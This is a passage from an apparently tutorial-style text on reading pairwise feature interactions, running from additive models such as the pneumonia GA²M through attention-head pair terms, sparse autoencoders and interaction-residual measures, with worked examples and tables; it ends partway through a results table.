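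The auditor can't tell from these counts whether "really" signals a negative review by itself or only with the other two words, so they need new reviews with "really" in other combinations. If the auditor makes up sentences, somebody also has to judge whether each one is positive, because running the model on them would show only what the model does.

The auditor then compares the pair with what is known about the subject. Writing down the expected sign before looking at the weight helps, because people can easily justify either sign afterwards. For example, "not" should reverse "good", so the auditor would expect the pair to have a negative weight. A positive weight would need a much better explanation.

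Even a pair that passes all these checks shows an association rather than a cause. Deleting "good" from a review that also contains "not" raises the toy model's score by 0.8, but the reviewer likes the film no better than before. Some participants Jin and colleagues interviewed treated feature importance as causal, and one planned to change her diet instead of exercising because the diabetes model gave more importance to body weight.

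### The pneumonia models

The best-known example of inspecting and editing such a model comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, but another system, which learned readable rules, had found that patients with asthma were *less* likely to die.

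This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they did better than average. If hospitals had used a model with this pattern to decide whom to admit, they could have sent these patients home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, but they couldn't know what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

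Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA²M on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets. It used 46 features and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its AUC on other patients was 0.857, compared with 0.854 for the same kind of model without pairs and 0.843 for logistic regression. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, but the effect was visible as a separate term. Caruana and colleagues suggested deleting the term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. They suspected the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk.

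The asthma finding is a main effect, but pairs can mislead in the same way. It also shows the limits of looking for a third feature. The hidden cause, intensive care, was not among the 46 features, so no comparison within the data could have revealed it, and finding it took people who knew how hospitals treat asthma.

The paper interprets one pair, age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the youngest had the highest risk, while among patients without cancer, risk rose with age. Caruana and colleagues think this probably reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Most of the patients were between 60 and 90, so an auditor should first count how many young patients had cancer.

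An auditor should also check how the data record missing values. Three of the five heatmaps in the paper involve blood urea nitrogen, which is 0 for most patients because the dataset uses 0 when nobody measured it or when doctors assumed it was normal. The zero edge of those heatmaps therefore shows the effect of having no recorded result, rather than a very low one.

### Three ways to remove a pair

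The auditor can remove (not, good) from the toy model in at least three ways, which give different models. They can delete the pair term in 0/1 coding, delete it in centred coding, or remove the pair and refit the other weights to the original data.

The table shows the resulting scores if "not" occurs in 40% of reviews and "good" in 30%, independently. The last two columns give the average *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% gets 0.693. In the column "pair real", new reviews follow the original model. In the column "pair false", the pair's effect existed only in the training data, and new reviews with both words have a true score of +1.3.

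| Model | Neither | Only "not" | Only "good" | Both | Loss, pair real | Loss, pair false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −0.30 | +1.60 | −1.10 | 0.631 | 0.702 |
| 0/1 term deleted | 0 | −0.30 | +1.60 | +1.30 | 0.710 | 0.626 |
| Centred term deleted | +0.288 | −0.732 | +0.928 | −0.092 | 0.661 | 0.667 |
| Refitted without the pair | +0.25 | −0.69 | +0.80 | −0.14 | 0.661 | 0.670 |

Deleting the 0/1 term changes only the reviews with both words. It is the right correction if the pair's effect is false and the model scores each word alone correctly, for example because someone mislabelled a batch of reviews that said "not good". If the effect is real, deleting the term is the worst choice, and the model does worse than one that always predicts 50%. The deletion also raises the average predicted probability from 51% to 57%.

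Deleting the centred term leaves the average score unchanged. Caruana and colleagues centre all their terms so that they can remove any of them without biasing the predictions. This correction is suitable when the pair is real but somebody wants a simpler model and can't retrain it. However, it changes every score, even for reviews that contain neither word. For example, the probability for reviews with only "good" falls from 83% to 72%.

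Refitting finds the weights that predict best without the pair, so it is the better way to get a simpler model if the training data are available and correct. Here it gives nearly the same result as deleting the centred term, because the words are independent. The results would be identical if the fit minimised squared error in the score instead of log loss. They differ more when the words are correlated: if the two words occurred together in 20% of reviews instead of 12%, with each word's own frequency unchanged, refitting would give "not good" a score of about −0.56, while deleting the centred term would still give −0.092.

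Refitting without the pair term is the wrong correction if the data are at fault, because the mislabelled reviews then pull down the main effects. The weight of "good" falls from 1.6 to 0.55, so the error spreads from reviews with both words to every review with "good". Similarly, retraining the pneumonia model without the asthma feature could shift part of the pattern to related features such as wheezing. The auditor has to correct or remove the bad examples before refitting.

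Whichever correction the auditor chooses, they should compare the loss before and after it on held-out texts, which were not used in training. They should do this separately for each of the four groups of reviews, because a large change in a small group can barely change the overall average. If a pair occurs in one text in 10,000, even 10,000 held-out texts would contain only about one example.

Held-out data from the same source can also mislead. If the same people mislabelled the held-out reviews, the results will look like the "pair real" column even though the pair is false, and the original model will seem best. Deleting the asthma term would probably increase the loss on held-out patients, since hospitals had sent those with asthma to intensive care too. The loss on such data measures how much worse a correction makes the predictions if nothing changes. The auditor needs data without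 the suspected fault to find out whether the correction is right, such as reviews from another source or a sample with carefully checked labels.

### Choosing another model instead of editing

A model edited by hand may no longer predict well. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead lets users pick another model from the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Its models have only main effects, which are step functions.

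If the steps are in fixed places, a model is just a list of weights w, one for each step. Near the best model, the loss is roughly a quadratic function of these weights, so the good models roughly fill an ellipsoid:

(w − c)ᵀ Q (w − c) ≤ 1

Here c is the centre, and the matrix Q describes how far the weights can move in each direction. The method adjusts c and Q to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping nearly all of it inside the true set. When a user asks for weights outside the ellipsoid, a program finds the closest weights inside it.

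In one example, a model of diabetes had an odd jump in risk at a blood pressure of about 60. Removing the jump would have raised the model's loss to more than 1% above the best, which was the limit for the set of good models in this case. The program instead took about 0.002 seconds to return a model with a smaller jump.

The set can also show that a strange pattern in a model is arbitrary. A model of deaths in intensive care had a deep dip at one value of the measure PFratio. Of 10,000 models sampled from the set, 7,012 had a downward jump there, but some of the others had an upward jump. Only about three of the 24,508 patients (about 0.012%) fell there, so the model could take almost any value at that point and fit equally well.

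Zhong and colleagues did not include pairs, but their approach should also work for a fixed list of pairs, because each pair weight is then another number in w. The weight of (not, good) is strongly negative in every nearly equal version of the toy model, so a request to set it to zero would fail, and the program would return a model in which it is still strongly negative. The weight of a pair of rare words can often have either sign, so the auditor could set it to zero with almost no effect on how well the model fits.

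Choosing another model therefore works well when the data leave the pair undecided, but not when the data are wrong. A model in which asthma raises the risk of death fits the pneumonia data worse, perhaps so much worse that it falls outside the set. If it does, the program would move the auditor's correction back towards the error.

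## Reading feature pairs inside neural networks

Most features in the models so far were things people can name, such as words or a patient's age, but features inside a language model seldom are. For every token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a long vector of numbers, called its *activity*, and a single number in that vector rarely means anything by itself. Most layers also pass these numbers through curved functions, which create interactions of every order. But in a few places the network just multiplies two quantities, and there we can calculate pair weights directly from the network's weights.

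### Layers that multiply

A *bilinear layer* computes two sets of weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them element by element:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Many language models use a similar layer that applies a nonlinear function to one of the two factors before multiplying them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that language models with bilinear layers, which omit this function, reached the same loss in the same training time and a marginally worse loss on the same amount of data.

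Take one unit a of the layer, with weights w_a and v_a. Its value is

(Σ_i w_ai x_i)(Σ_j v_aj x_j) = Σ_i Σ_j w_ai v_aj x_i x_j

which is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. Now choose an output to explain, such as the log-odds that a review is positive, and let u_a be the effect of unit a on it. Adding up the units gives

xᵀQx = Σ_i Σ_j Q_ij x_i x_j, with Q_ij = ½ Σ_a u_a (w_ai v_aj + w_aj v_ai)

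Averaging Q_ij and Q_ji makes Q symmetric and leaves the output unchanged, because x_i x_j equals x_j x_i. Each pair appears twice in the double sum, so its pair weight is 2Q_ij. The diagonal entries multiply x_i². For 0/1 features, x_i² equals x_i, so these entries are main effects. For other features, main effects can come from the layer's biases, which act like an extra input that is always 1. For any one output, a bilinear layer is exactly a pairwise model. Like a factorization machine, it computes its pair weights from shared numbers instead of storing them.

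The inputs of a layer deep inside a network have no names, so a list of the entries of Q would mean little to a reader. Pearce and colleagues therefore split Q into eigenvectors. Any symmetric matrix is a sum Q = Σ λ_k v_k v_kᵀ, where the vectors v_k have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The output becomes

xᵀQx = Σ λ_k (v_k·x)²

Each term depends only on the input's component along one direction. Keeping the terms whose eigenvalues λ_k have the largest absolute values gives the best approximation of Q with that number of terms.

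An eigenvector is not a pair, though. Suppose a layer contains only the pair (not, good) from the toy sentiment model. Q then has zeros on its diagonal and −1.2 in the other two cells. Its eigenvalues are −1.2 and +1.2, with eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, so

−2.4 x_not x_good = −0.6 (x_not + x_good)² + 0.6 (x_not − x_good)²

| Words present | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector | Sum |
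|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only one | −0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| both | −2.4 | 0 | −2.4 |

Two eigenvectors now represent the one pair, and a reader needs both to interpret it. Someone who saw only the first would wrongly conclude that each word lowers the score by 0.6 on its own.

Putting the toy model's main effects, −0.3 and +1.6, on the diagonal also changes the eigenvectors, and the eigenvalues become −0.88 and +2.18, although the pair weight is still −2.4. A single eigenvector with 100 non-zero entries involves 4,950 pairs. Eigenvectors are therefore useful for summarising what a layer responds to, but listing pairs requires Q itself. If d_i and d_j are the directions of two known features in the layer's input, the weight of their pair is 2d_iᵀQd_j.

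### Digits and negation

The first experiments used small networks that recognise handwritten digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) kept only 10 of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than 1% of the accuracy. Many of the eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits. However, looking at one eigenvector alone was misleading, as in the toy example. The three images that most strongly activated the top eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The network probably corrected for this with a negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image.

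Stacking layers makes the problem harder, because two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs. The 2024 method can trace these products through a tree of eigenvectors, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a network whose rule they knew. The network had to decide whether an image resembled a certain picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The decomposition gave one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the picture. (Squaring v_k·x makes a picture and its negative count equally.)

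To test the eigenvectors, they then calculated faint masks from those for the digit 3, without running the network, and added the masks to other images. The masks lowered accuracy much more than scrambled versions did, and the network often misread the altered images as 3s.

Their best-known example from language closely resembles the pair (not, good). In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they studied an output feature that activates on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest pairs combine a feature for negation with a feature that predicts a negative word, and neither kind of feature has much effect alone. For example, if the next word would probably have been "bad", adding "not" makes "good" the more likely next word.

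The matrix Q for this output feature had two outlying eigenvalues, +0.62 and −0.66. A single pair produces two eigenvalues of nearly equal size and opposite sign, and here the pair consists of groups of similar features instead of single words. When Pearce and colleagues computed the output feature from only the two corresponding eigenvectors, the result had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activity, or 0.76 when they counted only cases where it was active.

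This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the digits. The paper describes its example as cherry-picked and supports it with correlations instead of an intervention. The pair weights come directly from the layer, but the features come from sparse autoencoders, which reproduce the activity only approximately. The pattern may still be common. In three language models with bilinear layers, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, again counting only cases where the feature was active.

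### Attention scores as sums over pairs

Bilinear layers are rare, but nearly every language model contains another product. *Attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For a current token with activity x, a head computes a *query* W_Q x, and for each earlier token with activity y, it computes a *key* W_K y. The score of the earlier token is the inner product of the two:

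s = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀ W_QK y, with W_QK = W_QᵀW_K

The softmax function converts the scores of all the tokens into shares that add up to 1, and the head copies information from each token in proportion to its share.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this formula to explain why a head favours one token over another. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They first train sparse autoencoders on the activity at each layer, so that

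x = Σ_i a_i d_i + b + e

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, a_i is how active it is, b is a constant, and e is the error, the part of the activity that the features miss. Writing y in the same way, with activities a′_j and error e′, and multiplying out gives

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a′_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j) + terms that contain b, e or e′

The number in brackets is the pair weight of feature i at the current token and feature j at the earlier one. Swapping the features gives a different pair with a different weight. If 50 features are active at each of the two tokens, one score is the sum of 2,500 pair terms and the remaining terms. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest first.

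The terms with b correspond to main effects. The product of the query-side constant and a feature of the earlier token changes that token's attention score by an amount that doesn't depend on the current token. The product of a feature of the current token and the key-side constant adds the same amount to every earlier token's score, so it cancels in the softmax.

The terms add up to the exact score because the sum includes the errors. This would be true even if the dictionary missed half of the activity, but the error terms would then be large and the features could explain very little of the score. The feature labels are also approximate, because a person or a language model assigns them after looking at texts in which the feature is active.

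Kamath and colleagues also point out that a token's score alone doesn't determine how much attention it gets, because tokens compete for attention. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only other candidate has a score of 1, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the other token's score rises to 4, the share for "Sally" drops to 27%, even though its own pair terms haven't changed. The method gives every token's pair terms, including negative ones, but someone has to look through them by hand to find the important competitors. Many models also adjust the query and key transformations for each token's position, so a pair weight can depend on where the two tokens are.

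### What the pairs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's earlier method could show that a model answered "Sally" because a head had copied "Sally" from earlier in the text, but not why the head had chosen that token. The team now looked for the heads that carried the most information between two features and read the pair terms of those heads. The table lists five of their cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024:

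| Task | What raised the score | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the name after a second "Aunt" | The feature "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" | Reduce that feature in the scores | The model names other aunts |
| Give the opposite of "petit" in French | "Opposite" at the current token, "adjective" at an earlier one | Reduce "opposite" | It gives synonyms of "petit" |
| Choose the year in which World War II ended | "Correct answer" at the right option | Move that feature to a wrong option | Its answer changes |
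| Is a banana yellow? | "Yellow" with "banana", in certain heads | Replace "yellow" with "red" | "Yes" becomes "No" |
| Is 18 + 5 = 23? | "Numbers five apart" with "5", in the same heads | None reported | |

The banana case shows why one needs to read pairs separately for each head. In Haiku, yellow and banana raise the score in one group of heads and lower it in another. The signs reverse for red and banana. Kamath and colleagues call the groups concordance and discordance heads. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. The same heads appear to check the sum in the last row, though only observation supports that.

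In the multiple-choice case, part of the score was a main effect. The query-side constant raised the score for tokens marked as correct answers in any context, and the heads attended to those tokens even more strongly when the text called for a choice among options.

Even in the simplest case, the team had to change the scores in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to stop the model from repeating "Sally". They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name. They needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of all the others.

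The table also simplifies each case. With "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairs contributed independently. One matched "Mary" at the current token with "the token after Mary" at "Sue", and the other matched "name of an aunt or uncle" at both tokens. The cross terms between them were weak. Kamath and colleagues found several other pairs and call their description a dramatic oversimplification.

The interventions are good evidence that the labelled features matter for the model's answer, but weaker evidence about specific pairs. Reducing a feature at one token weakens all its pairs at once, along with its main effect. Isolating one pair would take a second difference, which requires four runs. The formula already gives the pair's exact contribution to the score, so this test is only needed for the pair's effect on the model's final answer, which also depends on many computations after the score.

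Sometimes the explanation is incomplete. Kamath and colleagues wanted to know how Haiku had marked 1945 as correct, but the inputs from other tokens were hidden in the autoencoders' errors.

### From pairs to rules

Kamath and colleagues explain one text at a time, while Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to describe what an attention head does in any text. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small and looked for feature pairs that activate each output feature.

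To activate an output feature through an attention head, a key feature must attract attention from the query feature, which depends on their pair weight in the score. It must also increase the output feature once the head copies it, which Friedman and colleagues measure with a *value score*. If the pair weight and value score are both high, they write a rule. For example, one feature in the first layer becomes active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier.

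The input dictionary has 24,576 features, which form about 604 million query-key pairs, so the method first narrows them down. For each output feature, it keeps the 100 key features with the highest value scores, and for each of these, the 100 query features with the largest pair weights. It then ranks the remaining 10,000 pairs either by the product of value score and pair weight or by how much a small change in the pair weight would change the output feature.

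About 100 rules per feature were enough to describe most features well. This is encouraging for a single feature, but at that rate the whole model, with 2,048 features in each of 144 heads, would need about 29 million rules. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still described them less well.

The test was also fairly easy because it compared the texts in which a feature was most active with random texts in which it was inactive. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours rules that are too broad, since random texts seldom contain near misses.

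The most interesting rules concern absence. One output feature becomes active at "com" after "://", that is, at the end of a web address, unless the address contains "twitter". These are its scores:

| Earlier token | Pair weight with "com" | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | +0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

"Twitter" lowers the output feature mostly by drawing attention away from "://", and only slightly directly. Looking only at texts in which the feature is active would not reveal this, because they don't contain "twitter".

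More than a quarter of the features in the first layer have such a distractor according to the paper's abstract, and more than a third according to its introduction. To test distractors in that layer, Friedman and colleagues took texts that activated a feature and put one to four copies of the distracting word in front. The average activity fell with each added copy.

They also found a few counting rules. For example, one feature becomes more active the more often "games" has appeared. A list of pairs doesn't express this kind of rule well, because the effect depends on how many tokens share the attention.

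Their calculation leaves out the input autoencoder's errors, which Kamath and colleagues keep as separate terms. It also assumes that one feature at each token decides the outcome, but a positive pair and a negative pair can be active at the same two tokens. For example, one pair might raise the attention score from "then" to "If" while another lowers it because the two words are far apart.

### Finding a match without a dictionary

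Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the feature dictionary altogether. Instead, a person chooses a property in advance, such as being a fruit, and the method finds where a head compares it:

1. Collect queries q from prompts that ask for the property, such as a list of words followed by a request for the fruits.
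2. Collect keys k from words that match the request, and others from words that don't.
3. Average the matrix qkᵀ over the matching words, do the same for the others, and subtract. The result is the *contrastive covariance* ΔC.
4. Split ΔC into a sum of terms σ u vᵀ, each with a direction u for queries, a direction v for keys and a size σ. Keep as many terms as it takes to cover 99% of the total squared size.

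The average score of the matching words exceeds that of the others by Σ σ (u·v), up to a constant factor. A term with a large σ therefore raises the scores of matching words only if its two directions, u and v, are similar. Since ΔC describes how queries and keys vary together in the chosen prompts, it could also reflect other properties that happen to occur with the chosen one.

On artificial tasks with two known hidden variables, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both variables. When the head had too few, it packed the variables into shared dimensions during training, and the method could not separate them.

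Lee and colleagues then applied it to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, a language model from Meta. They studied attention heads that pick out the words of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories needed only one direction. To test the directions, the team took the key of a fruit and the key of an animal and swapped only their parts along these directions. This moved much more attention from the fruit to the animal than swapping their parts along five random directions. Some attention stayed on the fruit, so these heads must use other information too.

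A second experiment used prompts that describe objects in labelled boxes, followed by a question such as which box the jam is in. The heads could find the box by the order in which the objects appeared or by the word "jam". The order was represented in two or three directions and the word in nine or ten. Swapping either part alone moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

The same directions divide each attention score into a part for the order, a part for the word and a remainder. The three parts always add up to the score, but if the directions for order and word overlap, the part calculated first includes the overlap. Lee and colleagues start with the order because it has fewer directions. Their example has a visible remainder.

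The method requires the user to specify what to look for, so it can check a suspected match between query and key but can't list all the pairs in a head.

### An autoencoder with pair terms

Bilinear layers and attention heads multiply as part of the network's own computation, whereas in PolySAE, the autoencoder by Koromilas and colleagues, the multiplication is part of the tool that describes the network. PolySAE's pair terms therefore describe the autoencoder exactly, but they apply to the language model only to the extent that the autoencoder describes it correctly.

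An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds activity by adding up one direction for each active feature. The sum of a "star" direction and a "coffee" direction is the same kind of mixture whether a text is about Starbucks or about a film star drinking coffee. To tell these apart, the dictionary needs a separate feature for Starbucks. PolySAE can instead add a third direction when both features are active:

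x̂ = b + Σ_i z_i a_i + λ₂ Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j b_ij + terms for three features

Here z_i is the activity of feature i, a_i is its direction and b_ij is the direction for the pair of features i and j. The learned number λ₂ sets the overall size of the pair terms. The decoder also has terms for three features, so it isn't strictly a pairwise model.

PolySAE doesn't store the 134 million pair directions of its 16,384 features. It gives each feature a short vector U_i, with 64 numbers in the version for GPT-2 Small, and computes

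b_ij = Σ_r U_ir U_jr c_r

from 64 shared directions c_r. With only two shared directions, if "star" had the vector (0.5, 0.2) and "coffee" had (0.4, −0.5), their pair direction would be 0.2c₁ − 0.1c₂. The strength of the pair is the length of this direction, scaled by λ₂:

B_ij = λ₂ ‖Σ_r U_ir U_jr c_r‖

The decoder counts each pair in both orders, so the actual contribution is twice as large, but this doesn't affect the ranking. The strength shows how much the pair adds but not what it adds, and it doesn't depend on how often or how strongly the features are active.

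This strength hardly correlated with how often two features occur together. Comparing it with an ordinary autoencoder adds little to that result, because an ordinary autoencoder has no pair weights. The comparison used covariance instead, which is closely tied to co-occurrence.

#### Are the pairs meaningful?

Some of the strong pairs are easy to understand. "Star" and "coffee" are both active at "Starbucks", where the ordinary autoencoder had a feature for companies like Apple and Google. "Genetic" and "mod" are both active at "genetically-modified", and "business" and "man" at "businessman". Koromilas and colleagues selected these examples, so they also had the language model GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the pairs with non-negligible strength. It gave 8,550 of them, or 12%, a score above 0.9 out of 1.

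However, GPT-4o-mini was given only typical words for each feature and texts in which both were active, and it rated how well the texts matched the combination of the two ideas. A text about Starbucks would match "star" and "coffee" even if the pair direction were zero. Rating pairs with almost no strength would show how much of the 12% is due to the pair terms.

#### Better features, similar reconstruction

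To measure the benefit of the extra terms, Koromilas and colleagues tested how well a single feature can classify texts, for example by topic or sentiment. They used four language models and three types of sparse autoencoder. The table averages the three types and gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall (100 is perfect):

| Language model | Ordinary autoencoder | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|
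| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 |

When the classifier could use only one feature, PolySAE did better than the ordinary autoencoder in all twelve comparisons, by 8.3 points on average. The gain was smallest for Gemma, the largest of the four models. With five features, the average advantage fell to about 5.5 points, and one of the ordinary autoencoders for Gemma did better than its PolySAE version. The ordinary autoencoders therefore often contained the information, but spread over more features.

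These scores measure the quality of single features, since the classifier never uses a pair. Training with pair terms therefore seems to make the single features cleaner. However, PolySAE's reconstruction error was higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, lower in three and the same in two, with mostly small differences. If the pair terms captured much that sums cannot, we would expect the error to be lower.

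#### A test of the features, not the pairs

Koromilas and colleagues also tried to steer GPT-2 Small with 27 pairs of features, such as "Canada" and "oil". They added both features' directions to the model's activity while it wrote, and checked whether the expected word became more likely. With PolySAE's directions, it did in 230 of 324 cases. Given a prompt about a controversial pipeline across a border, the model wrote "Keystone XL" with PolySAE's directions, but named another Canadian pipeline with directions from an ordinary autoencoder. Averaged over each pair's prompts, PolySAE did better than the ordinary autoencoder on 21 of the 27 pairs.

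The intervention added a_i + a_j, the sum of the two single directions, and left out b_ij, so it does not test the paper's claim that the learned interactions have a causal effect. It shows that PolySAE's single features are useful for steering, which fits the classification results. Testing the pair of "star" and "coffee" would require adding or removing b_ij itself while keeping both features active, and checking whether the probability of "Starbucks" changes.

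## Measuring what a pairs-only account leaves out

The terms of a pairwise model add up to its score, so a complete list of them accounts for everything the model does. The model may still miss something in the data. If three words act together in real reviews, the toy sentiment model has no term for their joint effect, and reading its weights won't reveal the gap. Finding it requires comparing the model's predictions on new reviews with those of a model that allows larger groups.

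A pairwise description of a larger model can also be wrong about that model. Suppose a neural network computes the toy score, plus the extra 1.2 from the Shapley examples when a review contains "not", "good" and "boring". For those reviews, the toy model's terms add up to 1.2 less than the network's score. Finding this error requires many runs of the network but no labelled reviews.

### Additive models with triples

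Lou and colleagues compared pairwise models with random forests, which can use feature groups of any size, so the comparison couldn't show which size mattered. In 2022, Enouen and Liu raised the limit on group size step by step in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*. They train an ordinary neural network, measure how strongly groups of features interact in it, and keep the groups whose interaction strength is above a threshold. To limit the search, they consider a triple only if at least two of its three pairs passed that threshold. They then train a new model that adds up one small network for each selected feature or group.

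The table shows the error on test data (mean squared error, lower is better), except in the last two rows, which show the AUC (higher is better):

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to five | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy use | 19,735 | 30 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 13 | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
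| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 6,497 | 12 | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Year of a song | 515,345 | 90 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 32,254 | 30 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
| Higgs boson | 11,000,000 | 28 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

Adding pairs to single features usually improved predictions much more than adding triples to pairs. On appliance energy use, even pairs made predictions worse, because the extra terms fitted noise. The number of candidates also grows quickly with group size, since thirty features form 435 pairs, 4,060 triples and 142,506 groups of five.

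The unrestricted network stayed ahead on the two largest datasets. Enouen and Liu infer that groups of more than five features matter there, but their own results show that part of the gap comes from how well each method fits its terms. Another pairwise model, built from decision trees trained like a neural network, beat their model with groups of five on both datasets, with an error of 0.806 on the songs and an AUC of 0.811 on the Higgs data. When they added triples to the tree-based model, its error on California house prices fell from 0.222 to 0.175, a bigger improvement than they got from adding triples to their own model. Comparing group sizes is therefore informative only if the fitting method stays the same, and even then the answer depends on the method.

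One of the triples for house prices is latitude, longitude and the population of the census block. Latitude and longitude together give the location, so a person might reasonably think of this triple as a pair of location and population.

Also in 2022, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, extended the idea behind factorization machines to triples, so their method can handle very large problems. Their largest table of data has 146,016 word features from newsgroup posts, which form about 10.7 billion pairs and 519 trillion triples. These are the results for models without curved functions of the single features:

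| Dataset | Features | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (root mean squared error, lower is better) | 8 | 0.735 | 0.647 | 0.641 | 0.501 |
| Home loans (AUC) | 23 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| Forest cover (accuracy) | 54 | 72.5% | 77.3% | 80.7% | 96.9% |
| Newsgroup topics (accuracy) | 146,016 | 82.4% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

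Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairs are enough to match neural networks on most real tabular datasets. Forest cover is a clear exception. With curved functions for each feature, going from pairs to triples raised accuracy from 77.7% to 88.6%, a larger gain than going from single features to pairs. The model with triples was still far behind the neural network. For the newsgroup posts, triples of words added only half a percentage point. None of these models gives a short list to read, since nearly every pair and triple has a weight.

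### The variance that pairs don't explain

To test a description of a network, one can ask how much of the network's behaviour remains unexplained when the description may use only single features, or only single features and pairs. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, do this for the features of sparse autoencoders:

1. For one prompt, find the 16 most active features at a chosen layer and token.
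2. Choose a random subset of them to keep, each with probability ½. Subtract the contributions of the others from the network's activity and leave everything else unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.
3. Run the rest of the network and record one number, such as how much it prefers the right answer to a wrong one.
4. Repeat this for 384 subsets. Fit a model with terms for groups of up to r features to 256 of the results, and measure its error on the other 128.

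The *SAE additivity residual* of order r is

SAR_r = (mean squared error of the best model of order r) / (variance of the recorded number)

SAR₁ is the share of the variance left unexplained by single-feature terms, and SAR₂ is the share still unexplained after adding pairs. The fraction of SAR₁ that the pairs explain is (SAR₁ − SAR₂)/SAR₁.

Take the network that adds 1.2 to the toy score when all three words are present, and keep or delete each word with probability ½. For a single word, the average effect is the change in score from adding it, averaged over all combinations of the other words. For a pair, it is the average second difference. Ma and colleagues prove that the variance due to each group is the square of its average effect, divided by 4 for a single feature, 16 for a pair and 64 for a triple:

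| Group | Average effect | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −1.2 | 0.3600 |
| "good" | +0.7 | 0.1225 |
| "boring" | −1.2 | 0.3600 |
| "not" with "good" | −1.8 | 0.2025 |
| "not" with "boring" | +0.6 | 0.0225 |
| "good" with "boring" | +0.6 | 0.0225 |
| All three | +1.2 | 0.0225 |
| **Total** | | **1.1125** |

The pairs and the triple together contribute 0.27 to the total, so SAR₁ is 24.3%. The triple alone contributes 0.0225, so SAR₂ is 2.0%. Pairs therefore account for 92% of what single words leave out.

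The residual is only 2%, even though the triple changes the probability for the review with all three words from 7% to 20%. The best pairwise model makes up for most of this effect by changing its other weights. It gives (not, good) a weight of −1.8 and the other two pairs +0.6 each (the same values as the Shapley interaction index), so it is off by only 0.15 on every combination. A low SAR₂ therefore means that *some* pairwise model predicts the network well, but that model's weights can differ from the network's own.

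Ma and colleagues applied the measure to three language models. The table gives the median over prompts for an early and a late layer. The tasks are repeating a name, recalling a fact, working out which of two people received something, and comparing numbers:

| Model | Task | SAR₁, early | Recovered by pairs | SAR₁, late | Recovered by pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | Name | 11.2% | 58% | 1.2% | 71% |
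| | Fact | 17.2% | 69% | 7.6% | 86% |
| | Recipient | 22.6% | 56% | 7.3% | 84% |
| | Numbers | 20.5% | 62% | 6.4% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | Name | 17.7% | 53% | 2.0% | 79% |
| | Fact | 26.6% | 44% | 5.5% | 83% |
| | Recipient | 12.7% | 34% | 1.5% | 76% |
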